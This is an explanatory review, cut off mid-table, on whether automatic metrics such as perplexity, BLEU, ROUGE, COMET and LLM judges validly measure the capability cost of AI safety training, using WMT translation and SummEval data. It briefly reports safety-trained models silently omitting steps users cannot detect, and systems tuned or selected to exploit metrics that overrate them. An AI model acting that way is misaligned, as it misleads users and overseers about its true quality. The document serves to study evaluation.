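# Are automatic metrics valid for measuring the capability cost of safety interventions?

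## What capability cost means and how metrics are checked against people

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Models learn from large amounts of human writing, which includes insults, dangerous instructions and private facts, so developers may train a model to refuse certain requests, steer it away from abusive language, or try to remove what it learned about a pathogen. A *safety intervention* is any change to a model, its training or its output that aims to reduce harm.

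The *capability cost* of a safety intervention is the loss in quality or ability on legitimate uses, compared with the same model without the intervention. Suppose a company makes its writing assistant less toxic, but the new version writes flatter prose and occasionally gets the date of a battle wrong when the old version got it right. Both losses are part of the capability cost. Date errors that the old version also made are not.

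Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, define capability cost similarly, as how much less useful safety training makes a model on harmless questions, compared with a counterpart without that training. They found that outright refusals explain only part of the loss. A safety-trained model may answer but leave out the practical steps or the precise figure that its counterpart would have given, and a user who sees only that answer has no way to notice the omission.

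Making a model safer may make it worse at other things because of how it stores concepts. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap. Changing the direction that corresponds to harmfulness, for example, would then also disturb other concepts that share the space, which could reduce general ability and coherence. The hypothesis is unconfirmed, but it is a reason to look for damage far from the behaviour that developers set out to change.

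The obvious way to look for a capability cost is to have people read and rate the outputs of both versions. This is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly rely on *automatic metrics*, which are scores computed without a person judging the output. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, while 13.0% used any human ratings. Automatic metrics differ a good deal in whether they can show a capability cost.

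### The scores in use

Perplexity is the oldest of them and the cheapest. Give a model a text of *n* tokens, note the probability *p* that it assigned to each token given the ones before, and compute

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

Suppose a model assigns the three tokens in "the cat sat" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, which average 1.386. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, 4, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step, on average. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) stresses that perplexity depends heavily on the text. A perplexity of 12 therefore means little unless the text is known.

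Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can evaluate the altered model itself by computing its perplexity on a fixed human text, such as a set of encyclopedia articles, or they can evaluate its writing by having a second, unaltered model compute the perplexity of text the altered model generated. Both calculations use only probabilities, so a false sentence in ordinary words may well have lower perplexity than a true one in unusual words, and repetitive text has very low perplexity.

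There is a subtler difficulty, which Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out mathematically. Perplexity mixes how often a model is right with how confident it is. In their simplest case a model chooses between two answers, always with confidence *c*, and is right a fraction *a* of the time, so that the logarithm of its perplexity is

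$$-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c).$$

A model that is right 90% of the time with 99.9% confidence has a perplexity of about 2.0, while one that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a better (lower) perplexity of about 1.65. An intervention that made a model less confident could therefore improve its perplexity even if the model also got more answers wrong.

A *fluency classifier* is a small model trained on sentences with labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", then applied to new text. It responds to grammar and word order. It has no access to the facts and usually isn't given the question the text was supposed to answer, so the false sentence "Paris is the capital of Italy" should pass easily.

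Overlap metrics such as BLEU, from translation research, and ROUGE, from summarization research, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference text. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well these metrics have performed. A correct paraphrase can score badly because it uses different words, and length also affects the score. Later metrics such as BERTScore handle paraphrase better because they compare numerical representations of meaning, but they may treat a sentence as similar to its negation. All of these metrics need a reference text, and a request like "help me word this apology" has no single right answer to use as one.

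An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score an output or choose the better of two. It is the most flexible of the metrics because the prompt can specify any criterion, such as helpfulness, accuracy or tone. Oliva and colleagues find that LLM judges often agree with people more than the older metrics do. They also have several known biases, and can give high scores to long, polished answers that are wrong.

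The last common type of metric is the test with an answer key, usually multiple choice. It is a sound measure of whether a model can pick or produce the right answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a typical example, altered a 7-billion-parameter model's internal activations while it ran, which cut unsafe outputs by about 40%. It reported the capability cost as a loss of 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over three tests of reasoning, school mathematics and general knowledge. That figure measures one kind of cost, but it would not change if the model's essays became dull or its advice vague.

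### Reliability, validity and agreement with people

A score is *reliable* if repeating the measurement gives about the same result. It is *valid* to the degree that it measures what researchers take it to measure, which here means a loss of quality or ability. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, borrow the distinction from educational testing, where an examinee's observed score equals a true score plus error. Random error mainly hurts reliability and averages out over many questions, while systematic error hurts validity and remains however many questions are added. ROUGE always gives the same number for the same summary and reference, but this stability doesn't show that good summaries get high numbers. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical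 tests when comparing results.

The usual evidence for a metric's validity is agreement with human ratings of the same outputs. Researchers express it with a handful of statistics:

- Pearson correlation, from −1 to 1, is high when the metric's scores and the human scores lie close to a rising straight line. The size of the differences counts, so a few outlying systems can distort it.
- Rank correlation (Spearman's or Kendall's) uses only the order of the scores.
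- Cohen's kappa applies to labels such as "better", "worse" and "tie". It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the latter, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.
- Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of pairs of systems for which the metric and the people pick the same winner.

Researchers can compare a metric with human judgments at two levels. At *segment level*, they compare scores for individual outputs, such as single translated sentences. At *system level*, they first average the scores for each system and then check whether the metric ranks the systems in the same order as people do. A metric can rank systems correctly while being wrong about many individual sentences.

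Pairwise accuracy counts winners even when the difference between systems is noise, a weakness that bears directly on capability cost. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the statistical certainty of the human and metric results. For every pair of systems, it computes one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric, then scores the pair as one minus the gap between them. If raters find two systems indistinguishable (a p-value of 0.5) but the metric strongly favors one (0.01), the pair scores 0.51. Plain pairwise accuracy could give the same pair a full point. WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, adopted soft pairwise accuracy for its official comparison of metrics in 2024. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that the best system-level entry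 in the 2026 round scored 0.924.

The choice of statistic can change how good a metric looks. Yoon and colleagues checked their LLM judge against one native speaker each for English, Korean and Chinese, on roughly 100 pairs of answers per language. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66, but when they dropped every pair that either the judge or the annotator had called a tie, the two picked the same answer 88 to 93% of the time. They find this reassuring because the disagreements are over whether a pair is a tie or one answer is better. It is less reassuring for detecting a capability cost, since the dispute there is often about whether any difference exists.

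### When a biased score still gives the right change

None of these statistics quite settles whether a metric can measure a capability cost. They describe agreement over a collection of outputs or systems, and a capability cost is a change between two versions of one model. Write the metric's score as true quality plus an error,

$$M = Q + b,$$

and subtract the score before the intervention from the score after it:

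$$\Delta M = \Delta Q + \Delta b.$$

The measured change in capability is the true change plus the change in the metric's error. Even a badly biased metric can measure the change correctly if its bias is the same before and after the intervention, because the bias cancels. If the intervention shifts the bias, the measured change includes that shift.

Suppose a model's answers deserve 70 out of 100 and an LLM judge scores 5 points too high. A safety intervention then lowers the score the answers deserve to 64.

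| | True quality | Bias | Score | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 70 | 5 | 75 | |
| After, bias unchanged | 64 | 5 | 69 | −6 |
| After, bias up by 4 | 64 | 9 | 73 | −2 |
| After, bias up by 8 | 64 | 13 | 77 | +2 |

The true loss is 6 points in every case. If the intervention also made answers longer, and the judge over-rewards length, the measured loss may shrink to 2 points or become a gain.

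Pass-or-fail scoring can also distort comparisons between versions, a problem that *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains for companies that test product changes with LLM judges. Suppose a judge passes 90% of the good answers and fails 95% of the bad ones. If those rates hold for both versions, a true improvement of 2.0 percentage points shows up as 1.7. The direction is right but the size is too small, because the bias from the same error rates changes slightly with the share of good answers. Now suppose 65% of the new version's answers are good and the judge passes only 87% of those, with its other rates unchanged. The same 2.0-point improvement then shows up as a decline of 0.25 points. Adding more test questions would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

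Errors that average zero over all the data can still distort a comparison between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a score that is slightly too high for one group and too low by the same amount for the other. The errors cancel in the overall average but add up in the difference between the groups.

A metric can correlate fairly well with human scores across a collection of translations even though its bias varies from system to system. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) studied XCOMET, which had come out best in the 2023 WMT comparison of metrics, with a segment-level correlation of 0.65 on Chinese-to-English translation. Human experts had scored the same translations by deducting points for errors. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for one system's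 translations and −10.2 for another's. XCOMET ranked the second system twelfth of fifteen, while the human experts ranked it last.

In a smaller case, a change in the metric's bias produced an apparent effect where there was little or none. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, had teams of three AI agents plan a trip, with one agent holding the wrong destination. When every agent could read its teammates' messages, the team's error rate, as scored by an LLM judge, rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and Rodrigues at first concluded that the mistake was spreading. But the judge flagged any mention of a wrong fact, and the agents were mostly reporting their teammate's mistake, not repeating it as their own claim. When only errors that an agent asserted as its own were counted, the change was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The study is small,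 with ten trials in the condition with shared messages, and people have not yet checked the new labels, which also come from LLM judges. Still, it is fairly clear that sharing messages changed what the agents talked about, and that this raised the judge's error rate.

Safety interventions seem especially likely to cause this problem. A model that has learned to be cautious tends to hedge, mention dangers and decline politely, and any of these may change a metric's score whether or not the quality of the answer changes.

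Schultzberg proposes validating a metric by measuring how each of many past interventions changed both the metric and the outcome that matters, then checking whether the first change predicts the second. He tried this on 183 headline changes from the website Upworthy, using an LLM judge to rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. About 93% of the variance in the measured clarity changes was signal, but those changes explained only about 2% of the variance in the effects on clicks. Clarity and clicks are different things, so this result doesn't establish whether LLM judges are valid in general, but it does show that a metric can be reliable and still have little validity for a particular outcome.

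### Three questions for every case

Checking a metric against people for a given safety intervention means finding out whether its score changes when people see damage, stays the same when they see none, and correctly reflects the size of the damage.

A metric should be tested both for staying steady when capability is unchanged and for falling when capability is damaged, because a score that never changes would pass the first test and one that falls after every intervention would pass the second. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties in seven LLM judges, which had to say whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits altered only the claim's wording. Others altered its meaning, for instance by deleting a hedge or widening the population it covered, and human annotators confirmed the direction of those changes. With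 cut-offs set so that the judges kept their verdict on at least 90% of the wording-only edits, they kept it on 94.5% of those edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered meaning. Most earlier work on judges had tested only steadiness, and these judges would have looked excellent on that test.

The size of a capability cost matters because people weigh it against a gain in safety. A developer might accept a 2-point loss for a large drop in harmful answers but reject a 10-point loss for the same drop. Yoon and colleagues use a sensible measure, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model without safety training, but it doesn't show how much better that model's answers are.

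Human ratings are the standard in all three questions, but they can also be wrong. Xiao and colleagues point to problems of consistency and reproducibility in how researchers collect them. Noisy ratings also limit how strongly any metric can correlate with them, so a low correlation may be due to the ratings rather than the metric. The correlation between two scores cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so if the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a flawless metric could reach a correlation of only about 0.71.

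Adding raters reduces the noise in human ratings, but it doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that read only surface features of two competing answers, and it reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. Some of that agreement isn't bias, since a better answer may well also be longer. But if raters simply like long answers, an intervention that lengthens answers also shifts the bias in the ratings. The ratings used to check the metric will then miss part of the damage to capability.

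## Machine translation metrics and human ratings

Since 2007, WMT has run a yearly contest for automatic translation metrics. The organizers collect output from many translation systems, ask people to rate it, and compare the ratings with each metric's scores. The contest is unrelated to safety, but it shows what happens to a metric's agreement with people when a new kind of system appears, and a safety intervention produces such a system.

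### BLEU and its successors

Papineni and colleagues introduced the overlap metric BLEU in 2002. For each *n* from 1 to 4, let $p_n$ be the fraction of *n*-word sequences in the translation that also occur in the reference. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = B\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\ln p_n\right),\qquad B=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right),$$

where *c* is the length of the translation and *r* the length of the reference. The factor *B* lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference. Without it, a system could score well by producing only the few phrases most likely to match.

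Suppose the reference is "the committee postponed the vote until Friday". The translation "the committee delayed the vote until Friday" means the same thing. It matches 6 of 7 single words, 4 of 6 pairs, 2 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU of 0.49. "The committee postponed the vote until Monday" gets the day wrong but has a BLEU of 0.81, because the changed word is at the end and so is part of fewer sequences.

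Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where accidents like this might average out. They won't average out if they affect one kind of system more than another. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) traces this concern to a 2006 paper by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, which reported that strong rule-based systems tended to get low BLEU scores. Rule-based systems translate with grammars and dictionaries that linguists write by hand. Competing systems at the time learned phrases from collections of human translations, so they were probably more likely to match the reference's wording.

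BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, but its correlation with human scores for English and German moved up and down every year between 2006 and 2016. The correlation was low for most years up to 2012, possibly because BLEU gave low scores to rule-based systems that people rated more highly. By 2016 few rule-based systems remained, and people mostly rated them below the statistical systems, so BLEU's low scores for them no longer conflicted with the human ratings.

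Later metrics are designed to credit good translations that use different words from the reference. chrF compares sequences of characters, so "walked" gets partial credit when the reference has "walking". COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings from past WMT contests, and it scores a translation using the source text and the reference. A variant, COMETKiwi, works without a reference. By 2022 the case for such trained metrics looked settled, and the subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) began "Stop Using BLEU".

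### Crowd ratings and expert error marking

In 2019 WMT's raters scored translations on a slider from 0 to 100 for how well they conveyed the meaning. The organizers discarded scores from raters who failed quality checks, put the remaining scores on a common scale and averaged them for each system, typically over 1,500 to 2,500 ratings.

A slider score doesn't record the annotator's reasons, and people use sliders very differently. *Hy-MT3* reports a comparison in which ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a single translation averaged 15.6 points, so a 20-point gap between two professionals would not be unusual.

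Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the slider with a count of errors. An expert marks each error and its severity. WMT's version generally deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7. Other experts can check what lowered a score. In 2021 Freitag and other colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to systems from the previous year's contest. The translators' ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' and put human translations clearly ahead of machine ones. Some automatic metrics agreed with the experts better than the crowd workers did, so good metrics may have been marked down in earlier contests for disagreeing with poor ratings.

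Expert marking is slow. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, used it for two language pairs. For the other fourteen, they used a lighter protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA). ESA annotators mark errors as minor or major without sorting them into types, then score the whole translation on a slider labelled at 0 ("broken"), 33 ("flawed"), 66 ("good") and 100 ("perfect").

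### How one broken system inflates a correlation

For years WMT ranked metrics by their system-level Pearson correlation with human scores, and leading metrics often reached 0.9 or more. Mathur and colleagues showed that such high correlations can depend almost entirely on one or two very bad systems.

Here is an invented example, with five systems of similar quality and one that is broken.

| System | Human score | Metric score |
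|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 32 |
| B | 71 | 31 |
| C | 72 | 33 |
| D | 73 | 30 |
| E | 74 | 31 |
| F (broken) | 20 | 10 |

Pearson's correlation divides the sum of the products of the two scores' deviations from their means by the square root of the product of their summed squared deviations. For systems A to E that is

$$r=\frac{-3}{\sqrt{10\times 5.2}}\approx-0.42,$$

so the metric tends, if anything, to rank the better systems lower. With system F included it becomes

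$$r=\frac{924.3}{\sqrt{2263.3\times 386.8}}\approx 0.99.$$

Adding F doesn't make the metric any better at comparing A to E. It shows only that the metric can detect a broken system, but F lies so far from the rest that this one success outweighs everything else. Pairwise accuracy is less distorted by such an outlier. The metric orders 3 of the 10 pairs among A to E correctly, and 8 of 15 once F is added.

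Some cases in the real data are nearly as extreme. For English-to-German translation in 2019, YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source text and uses no reference, had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across 22 systems. After Mathur and colleagues removed two outliers, the correlation was −0.01. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81, while that of the neural metric ESIM fell only from 0.99 to 0.93, so the gap between those two metrics grew from about 0.02 to 0.12. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

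They measured how far each system's human score lay from the median, in units of 1.483 times the median of those distances, and removed systems more than 2.5 units away as outliers. In the example above, F is about 23 units from the median, and no other system is more than 1.2 units away. The method uses the median because a very bad system would distort the mean and standard deviation that would otherwise be used to detect it.

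Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English-to-Russian system, and its correlation with human ratings was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. Mathur and colleagues still advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because scoring a terrible system highly is a serious mistake that readers should know about.

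Removing outlier systems often leaves only a few similar ones, and the correlation between metric scores and human ratings is then mostly noise. Among German-to-English systems, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings on those ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 on the top four, even though the two sets share three systems.

### From correlations to decisions about two systems

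The natural test of a metric for measuring capability cost is whether it leads to the same conclusion as human ratings about a pair of systems. Mathur and colleagues examined 1,362 pairs from the 2019 contest and distinguished two types of error. In a type I error, researchers accept a difference based on a metric when human raters find no significant difference or find the opposite one. In a type II error, researchers dismiss a difference that human raters find significant.

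Comparing systems by BLEU often led to both type I and type II errors. When the BLEU difference between two systems was not statistically significant, people still judged one system significantly better in about half the cases. When the difference was significant but under 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half. Even at 3 to 5 points, human raters judged about a quarter of the pairs to be of similar quality. Requiring a larger BLEU difference would reduce type I errors but cause researchers to miss more real differences.

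chrF, ESIM and YiSi-1, a relative of YiSi-2 that does use a reference, made fewer errors. But more than half of the wrong decisions that any of the five metrics in this comparison made were wrong decisions for all of them. Someone who checks an intervention with several metrics and finds no loss on any has learned less than the number of metrics suggests.

In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues tested how metrics rank pairs of systems on a much larger scale, with 2.3 million human judgments of sentences from 4,380 systems. COMET's rankings matched the human rankings more often than BLEU's did, and they concluded that relying on BLEU alone had led developers to deploy the wrong systems. WMT used pairwise accuracy as its system-level statistic from 2021 to 2023.

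Lavie and colleagues used the WMT25 data to estimate how large a metric difference has to be before it is likely to mean something to people. They fitted a curve that gives, for each size of difference, the probability that human raters also find a significant one. They then fitted a second curve for the probability that the metric difference is itself statistically significant. These are the sizes at which each probability reaches 80%:

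| Metric | For a significant metric difference | For a significant human difference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0–100 scale) | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF (0–100 scale) | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

The second figure is three to four times the first for every metric in the table. A drop of 1 BLEU point after an intervention could well be statistically significant but too small for us to be confident that people would notice it. Lavie and colleagues pooled fourteen language pairs to get these figures, which are therefore rough guides, and warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

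### The 2025 and 2026 contests

WMT25 compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems for each pair. Twelve of the metrics were general-purpose language models that the organizers prompted as judges. The source passages were longer than in earlier years, and the organizers selected them for difficulty. Humans rated only the half of the passages that the systems translated most differently, to avoid rating near-identical outputs.

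The system-level statistic was soft pairwise accuracy, the measure of whether a metric and people reach the same degree of certainty about which system is better. At segment level the organizers took each source passage in turn, formed all pairs of its translations, and counted how often the metric and the human rater agreed that the first was better, the second was better, or the two were tied. Metrics with many decimal places almost never give exact ties, so the procedure treats score differences below some margin as ties and chooses the margin that gives the best agreement. These are averages over the fourteen language pairs that had reference translations:

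| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Translation-only control | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source-only control | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The last two rows are controls, which are trained metrics that the organizers deprived of information. The source-only control has no access to the translation, so it gives every system the same score. Its 0.509 is about what a useless metric gets at system level, and COMETKiwi22, a top entry in 2022, did barely better. At segment level, the source-only control can be correct only on tied pairs, which suggests that ties made up roughly 19% of pairs. If so, picking a winner at random for every pair would score around 0.40.

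GPT-4.1 was the best metric for ranking systems, but on individual translations it did no better than the translation-only control, which has no information about what the source text meant. These results are compatible because a judge's errors on single passages can cancel when averaged over hundreds. The weak segment-level results may arise because a prompted judge tends to give several translations the same round number, which counts as an error whenever the rater preferred one of them. Lavie and colleagues do not settle whether this is the cause. A developer may therefore be able to use an LLM judge to detect that an intervention lowered average quality, but not to reliably identify which answers got worse.

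The University of Amsterdam's entry bears directly on perplexity because it scored each translation by the average likelihood that a language model assigned to its tokens. The team first adjusted the model so that likelihood would track quality better. The metric's system-level score was 0.466, below the source-only control, so its rankings were slightly worse than guessing. The model's own translations were among those it scored, which may have hurt the metric's performance. At segment level, the metric scored 0.464, better than guessing but below BLEU.

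The success of chrF and BLEU surprised the organizers, since trained metrics had beaten them for years. Both metrics measure overlap with a reference translation, so good references may explain part of their success. In language pairs where people had ranked the reference far from the top, the two metrics' system-level agreement with human ratings was about 0.15 lower than in pairs with excellent references. Most of the judges that worked without references did better in the pairs with weaker references.

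LLM judges came out ahead at both segment and system level in the October 2026 contest, whose figures for eight language pairs *Hy-MT3* reproduces. At segment level, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736, against 0.610 for COMET22 and 0.601 for chrF. The organizers had changed the segment-level statistic to a correlation between score differences, so these numbers can't be compared with those from 2025, and it isn't clear how much of the judges' gain is due to better models. At system level, chrF (0.890) again beat COMET22 (0.862) but trailed the best judge. According to WMT (2026), the references that year were machine translations that people had corrected or that an automatic process had selected, so chrF was to some extent measuring resemblance to other machine output.

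### When developers tune a system to the metric

A metric can also agree less with human ratings when developers optimize for it. Some translation systems generate many candidate translations and keep the one that the metric scores highest. Others use the metric as a reward during training. Both methods favor translations that the metric overrates. Suppose human raters would give one candidate 80 and another 76, but the metric gives them 78 and 80. A system that selects by metric score will output the second translation, which is worse but scores higher. With hundreds of candidates, the metric nearly always overrates at least one.

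*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gives automatic rankings, published before the human ones. It warns that the automatic rankings may favor systems that re-rank their candidate translations, and says the human ranking will replace them.

Lavie and colleagues measured the effect by recalculating system-level agreement on a set of translation systems very unlikely to have been tuned to metrics, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. They chose the systems by type, so some tuned ones may remain. On this set, agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET22, but fell from 0.789 to 0.786 for chrF and from 0.849 to 0.840 for GPT-4.1.

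Removing systems also changes which comparisons remain, and this alone can change a metric's score. For example, the score of Command R7B, a judge that developers are unlikely to tune to, fell by 0.090. But if the remaining comparisons were just easier, chrF and BLEU should also have improved, and they didn't. The metrics that improved were mostly COMET and others trained on similar ratings, which are the ones developers tune to. Tuning seems to account for most of COMET22's disadvantage against chrF in 2025, since the gap shrank from 0.080 to 0.016 when the systems were removed.

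The translation-only control improved even more, from 0.572 to 0.684. Developers are unlikely to have tuned systems to this metric, because it ignores the source text, but it was trained on WMT ratings much as COMET was. This suggests that tuned systems had learned a style associated with high ratings in the training data, whether or not the translation was correct.

The same thing could happen with safety interventions. A developer who tries fifty versions of an intervention and keeps the one with the smallest rise in perplexity has selected partly for less damage and partly for damage that perplexity doesn't detect. The reported perplexity will make the chosen version look better than it is. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used to train it, and the same advice applies to a metric used to choose an intervention's settings.

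### Failures that metrics miss

Some of the worst translations in WMT25 were in the wrong language, dialect or script. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic often produced Modern Standard Arabic, and some Serbian translations were in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic. The automatic scores that organizers used to choose systems for human rating showed no major problem with these translations.

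Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could identify catastrophic translations, defined as those a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the human scores to choose the best possible cut-off for each metric, and reported F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86% and GPT-4.1 74%, but COMET22 reached only 42% and chrF 17%. For Bhojpuri, a language of northern India, the second rater reached 78%, Claude 4 61% and COMET22 30%. So many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that flagging all of them would have worked almost as well as using a metric. Nearly every metric scored between 76% and 84% for Arabic, and a control that saw only the source text also scored 76%.

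These results seem at odds with the outlier effect, where metrics had little trouble identifying very bad systems. The difference may be in how the systems failed. A system that writes fluent text in a neighboring dialect fails a user who asked for a different one, but its output doesn't resemble the garbled text on which earlier metrics did well. There was a similar problem on the contest's challenge sets, which researchers construct to expose particular weaknesses. Fluent text that had nothing to do with the source scored higher than it should have, and scores on low-quality output were unstable.

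Lavie and colleagues note that trained metrics also do worse in domains unlike their training data and tend to give lower scores to translations into less common languages. They cite a 2024 study by Zouhar and colleagues that collected expert ratings of biomedical translations and found that metrics trained on human ratings lost much more of their agreement with people than untrained metrics like BLEU.

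Even on WMT's own material, agreement between metrics and people on single passages is low. *In the Blind* (2026) tested three trained metrics on the WMT25 ratings and found that they picked the translation people preferred in only 56 to 58% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Human annotators also score near this level. The ten in *Hy-MT3* averaged 54.7% on a different set of translations, measured against a standard that experts derived from the annotators' own scores. Some of the metrics' shortfall must therefore come from noise in the ratings. *In the Blind* also measured correlation with the ratings using only the translation people had rated best for each passage. It was 0.07 for COMETKiwi and 0.50 for MetricX, another trained metric.

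In one case, human ratings also failed to detect an expected loss of coherence. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared coherent document translations with mixed versions whose passages should have fit together less well. Raters using ESA gave the coherent versions 86.1 on average and the mixed ones 86.9, scores that a statistical test found equivalent. None of 14 automatic metrics responded to coherence either, and those designed for whole documents leaned further in the wrong direction than the others. A study that validated these metrics against ESA scores would have found good agreement about coherence, because neither measured it. If a safety intervention made a model's long answers less coherent, the change might go unnoticed in the same way unless raters were asked about each answer as a whole.

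### What to expect for a model altered for safety

Metrics should be good at detecting an intervention that severely damages a model's output in a familiar way, such as by making it ungrammatical. But this also makes them easy to overrate. Researchers often test an intervention at increasing strengths until the output becomes incoherent. If they report one correlation between metric and human scores across all the strengths, the incoherent outputs will be outliers that can bring the correlation close to 1, even if the metric doesn't track human scores at the mild settings a developer would use. Researchers can check for this by recomputing the correlation without the settings that produced incoherent output.

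At mild settings, the altered model is close in quality to the original, and metrics and people disagreed most about such close pairs in Mathur and colleagues' data. Type II errors, where the metric misses a real difference, matter most here because "no significant change in the metric" is the usual evidence that an intervention did no harm. For BLEU in 2019, that conclusion was wrong about half the time. Modern LLM judges rank systems much better than BLEU did, so their error rate should be lower if there are enough prompts to average over.

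Metrics may be more reliable for comparing an altered model with its original than for comparing WMT's systems, which come from different developers and can differ in almost everything. The altered model keeps most of the original's behavior, so more of a metric's bias should cancel. A model trained to hedge and add warnings may be an exception, because metrics may misjudge it relative to the original, as they misjudged rule-based translators relative to their rivals in 2006. Similarly, people liked GPT-3's summaries although ROUGE scored them poorly.

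Translation is also easier to score automatically than most tasks, because a metric can compare the output with a source text that determines what it should mean. For requests such as advice or a story, metrics are likely to agree with human ratings less than the WMT figures suggest.

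## Summarization metrics and human ratings

Two good editors could cut the same article to three sentences and share few words. Even so, overlap with a reference summary has been the default score in summarization research for most of the past two decades. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced it, under a name that is short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. In its basic form,

$$\text{ROUGE-}n=\frac{\text{number of }n\text{-word sequences in the reference that the summary also contains}}{\text{number of }n\text{-word sequences in the reference}}.$$

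Researchers now often combine this with the share of the summary's sequences that match, so that a long summary gets no automatic advantage. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually multiply the scores by 100 and call the units ROUGE points.

For the earlier reference, "the committee postponed the vote until Friday", ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores are 0.86 both for the correct paraphrase, which replaces "postponed" with "delayed", and for the false version, which replaces "Friday" with "Monday". The ROUGE-2 score is higher for the false version, at 0.83 compared with 0.67 for the paraphrase.

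People who rate summaries commonly score four qualities separately:

- Coherence is how well the sentences build on one another to form an organized whole.
- Consistency is whether the article supports everything in the summary.
- Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, including their grammar and formatting.
- Relevance is whether the summary picks out the important content and leaves out the rest.

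### SummEval

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of all four qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary. The articles came from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset in which each story's bullet-point highlights serve as the reference summary.

The expert and crowd raters hardly agreed, with a correlation close to 0. One summary ended a sentence with "camera camera camera", and the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency while the crowd gave it 2.8. The crowd gave only 3.4 to a summary that the experts considered flawless. The experts didn't agree well among themselves either until a second round, when they could see one another's scores and reconsider. Their agreement then rose from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement, though some of the improvement may just come from experts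 deferring to one another.

Fabbri and colleagues then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the experts' ranking of the systems with the automatic metrics' rankings. For this comparison they gave the metrics 11 reference summaries per article, whereas most test sets have one.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
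| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
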